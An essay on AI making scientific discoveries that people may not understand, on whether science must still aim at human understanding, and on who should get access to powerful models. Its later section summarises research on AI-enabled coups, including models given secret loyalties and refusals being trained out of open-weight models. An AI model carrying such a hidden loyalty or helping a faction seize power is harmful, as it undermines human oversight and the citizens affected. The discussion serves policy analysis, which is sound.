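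Chomsky had introduced a similar distinction in the 1970s between problems, which people can make progress on with the kinds of ideas they have, and mysteries, which remain as obscure as when they were first stated. He argues that any biological capacity has limits because it has a definite structure. The genes that enable an embryo to grow arms also prevent it from growing wings, and he sees no reason why the mind should be an exception. This view is often called "new mysterianism". According to *The mechanical philosophy and mysterianism* (2020), a blog post on one of his essays, Chomsky thinks that scientists are too dismissive of it and that "truism" would be a better name.

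Chomsky's main example is gravity. Scientists of the 17th century hoped to explain the world as a machine whose parts push one another. Newton's theory had the sun pulling on the earth across empty space, which Newton himself found absurd. Chomsky thinks physicists never solved this mystery, but gave up trying to make the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it.

The example is weaker than it looks, because physicists understood gravity in the sense that matters here, even without a mechanical picture of it. They could explain the tides with Newton's theory and apply it to newly discovered planets, and they noticed when Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit. In 1915 Einstein also removed the instant pull across empty space by describing gravity as a curvature of space and time that spreads no faster than light. McGinn mentions a similar case and concedes that John Locke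 now seems to have been wrong to believe that the true science of matter was forever beyond people.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn confuses being unable to arrive at a true theory with having a true theory that never feels natural. Quantum mechanics describes a particle as being in two places at once, which hardly anybody can picture, but physicists use the equations successfully every day. McGinn's evidence, that consciousness leaves people bewildered, suggests at most that the right theory would feel strange. Vlerick and Boudry point out that the ideas that the earth moves and that invisible organisms can kill people once felt strange too.

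This is a good reply to McGinn, and Vlerick and Boudry do not claim that it proves human minds can understand everything. But people can have a true theory without understanding it. A physicist who can predict how a new atom will behave and spot a colleague's mistake understands quantum mechanics, whether or not it feels natural. If a machine produced a true theory of consciousness and people could only feed in numbers and read off answers, they would be using the theory without understanding it.

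### Whether the comparison with animals holds

Rees and McGinn both use comparisons with animals to argue that closure is plausible. A chimpanzee cannot understand quantum theory, and humans are another species of ape, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if we were the first species to evolve with no limits on what it could understand. Our brains evolved to deal with food, rivals and weather, and the ability to understand everything would have been a strange by-product.

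But humans have language, which changes what a species can learn. A chimpanzee can show a useful idea to the chimpanzees nearby, whereas a person can write it down, and a stranger can correct it 200 years later. People can also improve the language. Multiplying 47 by 36 is easy for a ten-year-old using modern numerals but awkward for anyone using XLVII and XXXVI. The difference comes from the notation, since Roman brains were no worse than ours. People can also at least state the problems that baffle them, such as those in quantum theory, which no chimpanzee has done. McGinn warns that people may be able to state a problem without being able to solve it, and he compares them with five-year-olds trying to understand relativity. But some five-year-olds grow up to be physicists, so the comparison supports Deutsch at least as much.

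Language does not prove that people can understand everything, though. Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, says that ordinary language use is innovative without bounds, and he sees the same creativity in human thought. He can also believe that understanding has limits without contradicting himself, because an endless list can still leave things out, as the list of even numbers leaves out seven.

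*Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension* discusses some experimental evidence on this from Moro's work on languages that are "impossible" for the brain. In an experiment published in 2003, Moro and his colleagues taught German speakers some real rules of Italian or Japanese and some invented ones, such as always putting "no" after the third word of a sentence. No known language has rules that count words like this. As people learned the real rules, activity rose in Broca's area, a part of the brain involved in language. It did not rise in the same way for the invented rules, but people learned those too, apparently by treating them as puzzles.

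Chomsky can take the experiment as evidence that a mental faculty has a fixed structure. It also shows that when one faculty cannot handle something, the rest of the mind may be able to. Nobody knows whether there is always another way, but the experiment weakens the comparison with chimpanzees, because people seem to have far more ways to try.

### Results that are too long to follow

Some limits on understanding come from the number of steps in a process rather than from missing concepts. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that matter to whether its result is right. He calls it essentially opaque if the person, given the kind of creature they are, could never know them all. A weather forecast may take a quadrillion arithmetical operations. A child could check any one of them, but checking them all at one a second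 would take over 30 million years. A wiser person would face the same limit, because every step is already simple.

People can sometimes understand a result even when they can't follow the process that produced it. For example, a computer may try a billion formulas before it finds one short enough to fit on a postcard. Kaiser and colleagues argue that any theorist, human or artificial, can pass on a theory to others who share its concepts. They add that people accept new concepts by connecting them to old ones, as Einstein built space-time out of space and time. If they are right, people could reach even a very foreign idea in a series of steps from what they already know.

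Understanding a machine's discovery may take a great many steps, and a human student might need thirty years of lessons to reach a concept that AI scientists formed a week ago. In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), Carter expects AI scientists to form research communities whose concepts change faster than people can follow. He cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where some agents stopped using English with one another, though he admits that what they produce there is far from science.

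In practice, limits of this kind can look like closure. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 24 years of full-time work to read the first version of the Riemann proof, and about five weeks for the shorter version. One contributor to the discussion of Deutsch argues that for creatures with finite memories, limits of quantity amount to limits of kind. Deutsch would answer that people can always add more memory. Another contributor accepts that he could understand anything with enough additions to his brain, but doubts that his future self could explain it to him as he is now. Even if Deutsch is right about what people might become, that would be little help to anyone alive today.

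### How a better idea can shorten a proof

A proof may be long only because its author lacked the right idea. If two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, 62 squares remain, but 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cannot cover them exactly. A computer could prove this by trying an enormous number of arrangements, and the record of its failures would be correct but unreadable. A much shorter proof uses the colours of the squares. Each domino covers one black square and one white square, but the two missing corners were the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour are left and only 30 of the other.

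A result that the logician Kurt Gödel announced in 1936 shows how large such savings can be. A logical system consists of axioms and rules for drawing conclusions from them. A simple system may cover only whole numbers, while a stronger one also covers sets of whole numbers. Some theorems can be proved in both, and Gödel's speed-up theorem, which Fuchino translates from the German, compares the lengths of those proofs. It applies to any rule that a computer could use to turn one number into a bigger one, such as replacing 100 with 1 followed by 100 zeros. For infinitely many theorems, the shortest proof in the weaker system is longer than the number the rule gives for the length of the shortest proof in the stronger system. Under the example rule, if the shortest proof of one of these theorems took 100 lines in the stronger system, it would take more than 10^100 lines in the weaker one.

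Buss's *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* describes statements that show why this happens. Call the weaker system T, and let *n* be 10^100. The statement "T has no proof of a contradiction that is *n* symbols long or shorter" takes one line to write. If T is free of contradictions, the statement is true, and T can prove it by going through every possible proof up to that length. T also has far shorter proofs, but the logicians Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that even the shortest is enormous. Pudlák estimated that it has at least *n*/(log *n*)² symbols, give or take a constant factor, which is around 10^95 here, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

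A stronger system may be able to prove that T never leads to a contradiction. It then needs only one more step to prove that no proof in T of up to *n* symbols reaches a contradiction, since no proof of any length does. T cannot give this short proof, because Gödel showed that a system like T can state that it is free from contradiction but cannot prove it.

A proof that nobody can read may therefore become readable when somebody finds a stronger system or a better concept. But the speed-up theorem guarantees this only for some theorems, and anyone who uses the shorter proof has to trust the stronger axioms. No single system can make every proof short. If a computer could calculate a limit on proof length from the length of a statement, it could decide whether any statement was a theorem by trying every proof up to that limit, and logicians have shown that no computer can do this for every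 statement. If Wolfram is right about irreducible processes, some calculations also have no shortcut, even with new concepts.

It is less clear how often this affects theorems that people care about. *Length of proofs; Parikh; Sazonov*, a post on a logicians' mailing list, quotes a 1983 article in which the mathematician Joel Spencer wrote that mathematicians were only beginning to accept that some short, interesting theorems might not have short proofs. Wolfram Science gives Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of a simple statement that seems to need an immensely long proof. But nobody has shown that it has no short proof, and the sawn-off chessboard problem might also have seemed to need a very long one before somebody thought of using the colours of the squares.

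Very long proofs limit machines too. No computer will ever write out 10^95 symbols, so neither a machine nor a person can prove a theorem whose shortest proof is that long, unless one of them finds a better system. The difficult cases for people are proofs of perhaps a billion lines, which a computer can produce and check in a reasonable time but nobody can read.

### Understanding that nobody has alone

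People could divide a billion-line proof among themselves. Mathematicians have done something similar with the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of a large part of the mathematics of symmetry. About a hundred people worked on the proof over several decades, and their papers fill more than 10,000 pages. Specialists could explain their own parts, and a few people, including Daniel Gorenstein, could explain how the parts fitted together.

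This community seems to have understood the theorem, even if no member could have defended every page. But the case also shows how shared understanding can fail. In 1983 Gorenstein announced that the proof was finished, although one large part of it was not. Many mathematicians believed that somebody else understood the argument, but nobody completed it until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap with more than 1,200 pages of new work.

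A group understands a result only if each part has somebody who can explain it and answer objections, and somebody can explain how the parts combine. If a thousand readers each checked a thousandth of a proof, but none of them knew what the other parts were for, they would have good reason to believe the theorem but would not understand the proof, even as a group.

A good test of whether a group understands a machine's discovery is to switch the machine off and see whether the people can still explain the result, apply it and challenge it. Counting the AI system as a member of the group would make the question trivial, because the group would then understand every discovery as soon as the machine did. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) worries that people might fail this test because they may come to need AI to explain theories as well as to produce them, with no obvious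 way out of the dependence. This worry does not apply to a machine that, like a good textbook, teaches people well enough for them to carry on without it.

### What each position predicts

If Deutsch is right, people can learn any explanation a machine finds, even if they had not found it themselves. Attempts to teach it may fail for years, but they should eventually succeed with better notation, more memory or a cleverer teacher. He makes an exception for mathematics. He told Carroll that there is much in mathematics that people can never discover, although he suspects they can discover everything interesting. It would be hard to prove him wrong, because he could always answer that people had not tried for long enough.

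If McGinn and Chomsky are right, people's failures to understand should cluster in particular subjects, even when the explanations are short. The strongest evidence would be a theory of a few pages that several independently built AI systems could explain to one another and apply to new cases, while the best human experts could not, even after decades of good teaching. Nobody has reported such a case. McGinn also predicts, more specifically, that people will never understand the true theory of consciousness. If a machine produced a well-tested theory of consciousness that people could explain and extend, that should count against him. He might reply that they only thought they understood it. According to Vlerick and Boudry, he already says this about philosophers who claim to have solved the problem.

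If the real limits on understanding are length and time, the subject should matter much less. People would struggle most with long arguments and with concepts that depend on many other unfamiliar ones, and a result nobody had understood could become easy once somebody found the right idea. Some results would always be checked but not understood, though which ones would change over time. Machines that searched for shorter explanations would then be about as valuable as those that searched for new results.

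The discoveries of 2026 fit this last view best, and fit Deutsch's nearly as well. Biologists understood the ART repeats immediately, and the results people have struggled with have been very long. But these discoveries are a weak test of closure, because Claude and similar systems learned most of their concepts from human writing. A system that had formed its own concepts, from experiments or from practice against itself, would be more likely to find something people could not understand.

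## Whether science must still aim at human understanding

Even if people could understand everything that machines discover, doing so might not be worth the effort. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, imagine an oracle that answers any question correctly but never explains its answers. It could supply a vaccine against a new virus or a proof of an old conjecture. Most people would use the answers, and Heidari and Mohseni think they should. The dispute is over whether science would lose anything important if nobody could say why the answers were right.

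### The case that results are enough

Patients mostly want treatments that work. Surgeons in Boston operated on a patient under ether in 1846, and doctors then used general anaesthesia for more than a century without knowing how it worked. Psychiatrists have treated mania with lithium since 1949, and nobody can fully explain how that works either. It would have been cruel to withhold anaesthesia until somebody had worked out the chemistry, and the same is true of drugs that AI finds. If a drug would save 10,000 lives a year, 30,000 people it could have saved would die during a three-year wait for an explanation.

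Scientists also routinely rely on things they don't understand. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments depend on, and few biologists could do by hand what their statistical software does. Jeannot points out that chess players trust a computer's move because the computer wins. Suppose an AI system gives the right diagnosis in 99 cases out of 100, and a specialist in 95. A patient who chose the specialist because she could explain her diagnosis would run a greater risk of getting a wrong one, and people can give convincing reasons for wrong answers.

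Even experts may accept a result in their own field before they understand it. In November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced that it had used Claude to prove a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. In *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, Aaronson (2026) said he believed the proof although he had not yet understood it. The proof had a certificate from Lean and other experts had already gone through it, so his trust rested partly on their understanding.

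Machines might also take over the explaining. In *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, Borretti expects AI systems to become better than people at choosing mathematical problems and teaching the answers. In *Science Needs Scientists*, the physicist Iulia Georgescu responds to this sort of view by arguing that a theory becomes intelligible only when scientists have the skill to use it. A reader commenting on her essay asked what human scientists have that another layer of AI tools would lack.

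### Three reasons for wanting people to understand

Heidari and Mohseni accept much of this. So that their argument still holds as models improve, they assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than scientists at the core tasks of research, but not that it will act on human values. They hold that understanding belongs to a community, which must be able to explain and challenge its claims without depending on a particular AI system, and must pass that ability on to each new generation.

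One of their reasons is that understanding is valuable in itself. Someone who sees why the dominoes cannot cover the sawn-off chessboard gains something that a computer's bare "no" would not give them. Many people will agree, but this reason is unlikely to persuade those who don't, and a government cannot use it to work out how much to spend.

Another reason is that understanding helps people notice and correct failures, even in anaesthesia, which doctors long used without an explanation. In a few people with an inherited condition, some anaesthetics cause dangerous overheating that used to kill most of those affected. Researchers traced the reaction to an excessive release of calcium inside muscle cells, and a drug that blocks this release now saves most patients. They needed to know what was going wrong, but not a complete theory of anaesthesia.

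People can also misuse a correct result. After Aaronson's conjecture was proved, a computer science professor told his 137,000 followers that there was no longer any hope of quantum computers outperforming ordinary ones. The theorem rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which most experts already doubted. The professor later posted a partial correction. Aaronson could spot the mistake without understanding the proof because he knew what the theorem meant.

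An AI system with an excellent record may still fail in a new field, or pursue aims that people do not share. If people can check it only by asking another AI system, the same doubts apply to that system. *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* (Loh, 2026) compares the situation to driving, where it is fine to go faster than we can run but not faster than we can steer.

Heidari and Mohseni's remaining reason is that a society needs understanding to govern itself. If a system with a perfect record recommends closing a fishery for ten years and nobody understands why, the people who fish there can obey or refuse, but they cannot argue that the system has overlooked something or propose a better plan.

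### Putting a research project through the test

Heidari and Mohseni turn these reasons into a two-part test for handing a research task to AI. The scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and must keep the skills to do so. Accountable people must also decide which questions matter and what the findings mean.

Suppose a university team wants AI to help it find a drug against tuberculosis. The system can suggest a thousand lines of research, but a named researcher must answer for the one the team chooses, give reasons for it and be free to reject the system's top suggestion. The system can then screen millions of molecules. It can also propose a design for the clinical trial, as long as the researchers understand the design well enough to judge whether it suits the problem. Doctoral students should do the analysis without AI until they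 are competent, since otherwise there may be nobody to check the machines in twenty years. After the students finish the analysis, AI can rerun the calculations to look for mistakes. The researchers decide what the results mean and must be able to defend their conclusions without the system's help.

If the trial shows that the drug works but nobody knows why, doctors can still prescribe it. Heidari and Mohseni propose labeling such a finding in the scientific record as verified but not understood, and doing the same for a proof that has been checked but not understood. Researchers who relied on the finding in later papers would have to say so. Funders would treat the search for an explanation as research in its own right, and would give priority to findings whose failure would do the most harm or on which many others depend. A drug that millions of people might take would rank near the top.

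The test is less strict than it sounds. The tuberculosis team passes because it only has to defend the claim that the drug works, and it understands the trial that shows this. It would fail if it claimed to know how the drug works. It would also fail if it let the system analyse the trial by a method none of the researchers understood, even if the answer was right.

Heidari and Mohseni allow an exception for emergencies. When a faster result would save many lives, scientists may leave both the investigation and its interpretation to AI, though people still set the goals. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives must agree through a democratic process, and the researchers must disclose what they have done. Explaining the results then becomes a priority.

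### How well the replies to objections hold up

Heidari and Mohseni reply to five objections, most convincingly to the one that AI changes nothing because science loses understanding all the time. When scientists stopped doing long calculations by hand, specialists and toolmakers usually still understood them. AI can take over both a task and the checking of it, leaving nobody who understands how it is done. Even the computer proof of the four-colour theorem followed a strategy that people had designed, whereas an AI proof may have no strategy that anyone understands.

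They also have a good answer to the suggestion that a perfect AI would know what people value and could choose research questions for them. Even if a machine could predict an election with certainty, its prediction would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens having deliberated and voted. This is a strong reason for people to choose the aims of research, but a weaker one for them to understand the findings, since voters already decide on vaccination programmes without knowing much immunology.

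Another objection is that relying on AI is no different from relying on human experts. Heidari and Mohseni reply that people can question an expert and hold her responsible, while an AI system has no reputation at stake when it makes a claim. This reply is persuasive as long as nobody can independently confirm that the system is reliable. If its reliability could be confirmed, Heidari and Mohseni would have to argue instead that understanding is an aim of science in its own right, which the objector denies.

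Their weakest reply is to the objection that the understanding need not be human, since AI systems could join the scientific community and understand things on its behalf. They say that an AI's understanding would not be human understanding, which is true but only repeats their principle. They add that people would then control the world without understanding it, so the reply depends on the argument about self-government. They concede that their argument about catching failures would be somewhat weaker if people could verify that AI systems shared human aims.

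Heidari and Mohseni's reply about lives is also weak. It does answer the earlier example of 30,000 deaths, because patients need not wait for an explanation, but money spent explaining a drug that already works cannot be spent finding the next one. They admit this and say that their three reasons justify the cost, but they don't say how large a cost would be too much. The exception for emergencies also lacks a clear threshold. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year. If that makes the stakes exceptional, the exception could cover much of medicine, and if it doesn't, it is hard to see why a new disease with the same death toll would qualify. A democratic decision also takes time, which people may not have in an emergency.

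The need to catch failures seems the best of the three reasons, because it should persuade even people who care only about results. Catching failures does not require explaining everything. Anaesthesia became much safer while its basic mechanism was still poorly understood, because doctors had learned how it went wrong. That supports putting the effort where mistakes would do the most harm, as Heidari and Mohseni propose, and leaving many harmless results unexplained.

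### Thinking that one understands

A community could lose its understanding without noticing. In 2024 the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warned in *Nature* that AI could give scientists "illusions of understanding". Psychologists had studied one of these illusions long before. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday things such as zips and flush toilets, and people lowered their ratings after trying to write out an explanation. A scientist who has just read a fluent explanation by an AI system may be equally overconfident until a colleague asks a question.

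Messeri and Crockett also worry that scientists will think they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. Scientists may also treat the tools as neutral, although the data and the people who built the tools shape the output.

Some experimental evidence suggests that help from AI can weaken understanding. Heidari and Mohseni cite a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which people learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those who had AI assistance later understood the library less well and were worse at finding errors, and they had not saved a significant amount of time. The participants were beginners learning one skill, so the result is weak evidence about experienced scientists. Heidari and Mohseni still sensibly conclude that universities should stop trying to detect whether students used AI and instead ask them to explain their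 methods aloud, analyse data live and criticise unfamiliar papers.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

Mathematicians have discussed this for longer than most scientists. In the 1970s William Thurston proved theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers rather like the pages of a book. He worked so fast that others began to leave the subject, although he thought there was plenty left to do. In his 1994 essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics", he concluded that people had wanted his ways of thinking more than his theorems. In a later online answer, quoted in a Hacker News comment, he wrote that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding". An AI company that publishes hundreds of results at once, as OpenAI did in October 2026, might lead people to leave many subjects in the same way.

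The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) was published in June 2026. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. It says that mathematicians expect a proof to give them certainty that a conclusion is true and an understanding of why. It warns that automation could permanently destroy some of the broader understanding of the field, and that researchers may come to choose problems because machines can solve them. It also suggests that journals and societies might require human descriptions of the central arguments in machine-made results. Michael Harris, who helped write the declaration, says in Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really* that its foundations are ethical and that there is nothing rational about them.

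In September, twenty-five leading mathematicians went further in an open letter. The letter, quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. The mathematicians feared that mass-producing true-or-false statements could destroy the conditions that produce new ideas. They said AI's ideas would never become "fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them.

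The same month, other mathematicians founded the Association for Human Mathematics (2026). Its members promise not to work for AI companies or publish AI-generated text. They can also promise not to use AI in their core mathematical work. *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA* reports that the association had over 1,000 members by October, and that it calls those who make only the first two promises "vegetarians" and those who also give up AI in research "vegans".

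In an essay in Planet Musings (2026), an anonymous early-career mathematician objects that anyone who has to choose between using AI and letting their family starve will use AI. In one month, the writer had solved enough open problems with GPT Pro to fill ten papers, and found that it also explained proofs well. The writer considers talk of understanding true but unhelpful when young researchers need to know how to get a permanent job. But the writer can think of no reason to value mathematicians except their work to understand what AI produces. The writer proposes replacing journals with workshops where people earn credit by explaining results to one another in person.

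The statements may also describe mathematicians as they would like to be. Bessis argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* that the profession gives its best jobs to those who prove the hardest theorems and looks down on exposition. He cites G. H. Hardy, who wrote that people who make things have a profound and mostly justified scorn for people who explain them. Baker (2026) doubts in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* that mathematicians agree on whether their purpose is to foster human understanding or to discover new mathematics. Those who now defend understanding as the goal may also be defending their jobs, though Thurston made the same case long before AI threatened those jobs.

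Bessis also makes a more practical argument, in a passage quoted on Tildes, that a correct proof adds nothing to the body of mathematics if nobody can follow it. People built and organised Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, and he thinks machines could not translate proofs into Lean without its clear concepts. If he is right, even someone who cares only about new theorems should want intelligible mathematics. But Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) warns against assuming that AI cannot write good explanations or build theories. If it can, machines could organise the library themselves, and mathematics could remain intelligible even if no people understood it.

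For now, people are still trying to understand AI proofs. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009. In his October post on the "Mathocalypse", his name for the flood of AI proofs, Aaronson mentioned that she had been spending nearly all her time trying to understand OpenAI's proof of the conjecture. Although OpenAI had already supplied a version in Lean, nearly 200 people attended, in person or online, her three-hour explanation of how the proof worked in November.

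## The case for giving everyone access

People can't use or learn from a machine's discovery if its owner keeps it secret. Supporters of wide access want new knowledge to reach as many people as possible, as quickly as possible. Their reasons are economic and political, and the two don't always support sharing the same thing.

### Why withholding knowledge wastes it

Economists call a bread recipe "non-rival" because a million people can use it at once without leaving less for anyone else, whereas a loaf is gone once one person eats it. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, imagines a company that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a disk drive. To double its output, the company needs a second factory and a second set of workers, but it can reuse the design.

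Once somebody has made a discovery, stopping others from using it saves nothing. Arrow (1962) concluded in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that new information should be available for no more than the cost of sending it. In 2000, a year's supply of the drugs that keep people with HIV alive usually cost over $10,000. The next year, the Indian company Cipla offered a version for $350, so most of the usual price was not the cost of making the pills. Meanwhile, millions of people in Africa went without a treatment that chemists already knew how to produce.

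Arrow also saw that if information is free, companies have no incentive to pay for research. Patents create an incentive by letting inventors charge, but the price puts off some people who could have used the invention. Selling secrets doesn't work well either, because a buyer can't judge a secret before hearing it and has no need to pay afterwards. A government can avoid the problem by rewarding the inventor directly. In 1839 the French government gave Louis Daguerre a pension for his method of photography and published the instructions, although he had just patented it in England.

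AI companies can afford to give away some discoveries because they make their money from the model. Anthropic made the Riemann proof free to read, and the news coverage was good advertising for Claude. A company that found a profitable drug would have much less reason to give it away. Companies are usually least willing to give away the model itself, because training it costs so much.

### Four things that can be shared

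"Access" can mean being given a finding, an explanation of it, the use of a model, or the model itself. Google DeepMind has shared most of these at different times in its work on AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. In 2022 it worked with a European research institute to put the predicted shapes of over 200 million proteins in a free database. The database gave people the findings but not an explanation, since nobody had one.

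When the company announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, most scientists could use it only through a website that limited daily predictions and banned commercial work. Researchers protested that they couldn't check or build on a system they couldn't examine. In November the company released the code and let academics apply for the trained parameters so they could run the model on their own machines.

The economic argument applies to some of these things better than to others. Romer contrasts a design, which costs almost nothing to copy, with a skill such as the ability to add, which costs as much to teach to a second person as to the first. A finding is like a design, and so is a written explanation, though each reader has to work to understand it. A trained model is unusual because it is a skill that people can copy like a design. But a chip that is working on one person's question can't work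 on somebody else's at the same moment. Findings and model files are therefore almost free to share, but somebody has to pay for the chips and electricity each time a model runs.

The owner's control also depends on what it shares. A company that lets people use its model but keeps the parameters private can see what they ask, refuse some requests and cut off any user. It loses these controls once it publishes the parameters, and it can't take back a published finding either.

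### Problems that only local people know about

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never gather all the knowledge an economy needs, because much of it concerns particular times and places and is scattered among millions of people. A farmer knows which corner of a field floods, and a nurse knows which patients will not come back for a second injection. Similarly, if a few companies decide which research questions to put to the best AI models, they will miss problems they have never heard of and may neglect those of people who can't pay.

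John Costik's four-year-old son was diagnosed with type 1 diabetes in 2012. The boy wore a sensor that measured his blood sugar, but the readings appeared only on a receiver that had to stay near him. Costik wanted to see them from work, so he wrote a program that sent them to the internet. Other parents asked for the code, improved it and turned it into a free system called Nightscout, long before most of them could have bought anything similar. These parents knew what it was like to have a diabetic child at school, though they knew no more about diabetes than the manufacturer did.

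This is mainly an argument for letting people use the model. A database of findings would have been little help to Costik, because nobody had listed his problem. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) also says that people have different needs and that OpenAI, the company he runs, wants to give its users as much autonomy as it reasonably can. But Costik was a professional programmer, and experiments are needed to show how far AI can make up for a lack of such skill. Knowing that something is wrong also doesn't always help people judge whether a proposed solution is right.

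### What the heads of AI companies promise

The most ambitious claims come from the people who run AI companies. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman predicted in 2025 that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. Robots would help build more robots and data centres, until intelligence cost little more than the electricity it used. He put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy enough electricity for nearly 20,000 queries. A long scientific search, however, uses far more electricity than a single query.

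At a sales event held by Amazon's cloud business, an OpenAI partner, in December 2026, he said that models were bringing a "new renaissance". He said people would realise in 2027 that anyone with a good idea who learned to work well with AI could discover astonishing things, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei was less confident about AI helping poor countries than about it inventing cures, because corruption and weak institutions can stop a good technology from reaching people. High prices can do the same, as they did with HIV drugs. Amodei still hoped that within five to ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, people in poor countries would be healthier than people in rich countries are today. He took encouragement from the eradication of smallpox, which showed that a health campaign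 could reach almost everyone. His "dream scenario" for the economy was growth of 20% a year, which would make a country about six times as rich in a decade.

Both men sell access to AI, so they gain if people believe that everybody needs it. Even *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from a newsletter that favours rapid growth, called Altman "hardly a disinterested observer". The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that his principles also justify OpenAI's huge purchases of computing power. These interests don't make the claims false, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, says AI could bring enough abundance to give everyone a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy. The paper also warns that whoever controls superintelligence might use it to take over.

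### The danger of knowledge that only a few people have

Some knowledge is powerful only while it is exclusive. A group that discovers a flaw in a common operating system can break into computers around the world until somebody else finds and fixes it. Several countries hide nuclear missiles in submarines so that no enemy can destroy them all in a surprise attack. If only one country knew how to find these submarines, it could threaten the others in a way that it can't today. An investor who could reliably predict prices would get rich, but only until other investors had the same predictions.

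In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how a small group could use such an advantage to take control of a country. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs help from soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. During the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, for example, an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do these people's work, a leader might no longer need their consent.

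They describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone who works on the systems could give them a secret loyalty, which might survive after the army or the government starts using them. Or the leaders of an AI company, or a few officials, could have a much better model than anyone else and set millions of copies to work on weapons, hacking, strategy and persuasion. If the copies also improved the next model, a lead of a few months might grow into one that nobody could close.

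Such a lead might not be decisive. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it still couldn't stop the Soviet Union from taking control of eastern Europe. But it had few bombs, and they were useful for little except destruction, whereas a superior AI system could help with almost every task involved in taking and keeping power.

Davidson and his colleagues want several independent groups to have access to the most powerful capabilities, so that no faction has them alone, but they don't conclude that everyone should have a copy of the model. They also want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and to test them for secret loyalties. Publishing the parameters could undermine those refusals, because users can often train them out of an open-weight model. The argument from power therefore supports sharing access among institutions that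 can check one another, which might be courts, legislatures and rival companies, and not necessarily the whole public.

It also shows why using a model is less valuable than it may seem. A billion people could use the same system while one company decided what it would answer, who could have it and what the company kept for itself. The Decoder notes that Altman presents wide access, rather than competition among many providers, as the alternative to control by a few companies. OpenAI could supply that access while remaining dominant. In November, however, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* said that competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

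The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Altman named two ways AI could go very badly: people could lose control to AI, or one person or company could gain too much power. A month earlier, he had worried in an interview that efforts to prevent the first might cause the second, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026). For instance, if only a handful of companies are allowed to build advanced models, those companies will know things that nobody else can find out.

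Sam Altman doesn't favour unlimited access, though. His 2025 essay put the safety of superintelligence first and its spread second. By November 2026 he also wanted limits on how much smarter than people AI could become. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes his explanation that systems "vastly beyond our understanding" may also be beyond human control.

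### Sharing the gains without sharing the model

A company or government could keep its best model to itself and still share much of what the model produces. Amodei leans toward this approach in his essay. He wants a coalition of democracies to stay ahead in powerful AI and to offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support.

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any enormous profits. They would sign before anyone knew which of them would succeed, when the promise would cost them very little. In one illustration, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of the world's annual output. It gives away 1% of its profits between that level and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything higher. If world output were $100 trillion, a company that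 made $2 trillion would give away $209 billion.

The clause would be hard to enforce against a company that rich, which could also lower its official profits by spending the money on more computers. Promises can also change. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with the rest to go to its non-profit parent, but it abandoned the cap when it restructured in 2025. Even a company that kept its word would share only money, and the people who received it would have no say over what the model worked on. *Our principles* says that governments may need to consider "new economic models" so that everyone can take part, but doesn't specify any.

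Governments could give people more say by building their own models, or by buying time on commercial ones for hospitals, universities and schools. The United States began a pilot programme in 2024 that supplies researchers with computing power, data and models. In 2025 Swiss public institutions released Apertus, a language model with public parameters, training data and code, but it was far less capable than the leading commercial systems.

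Several countries could also pay for a model together, as European governments did for the particle physics laboratory CERN. They could divide its time fairly by following the example of the Hubble Space Telescope. Researchers anywhere can apply to use the telescope, a panel chooses the best proposals, and the data usually become public within a year. If the countries ran their model in the same way and published its answers, scientists in Malawi could ask it about malaria without owning a data centre, and nobody would have to release the model. The choice of panel would matter a great deal, however, because its members would decide whose questions the model answered.

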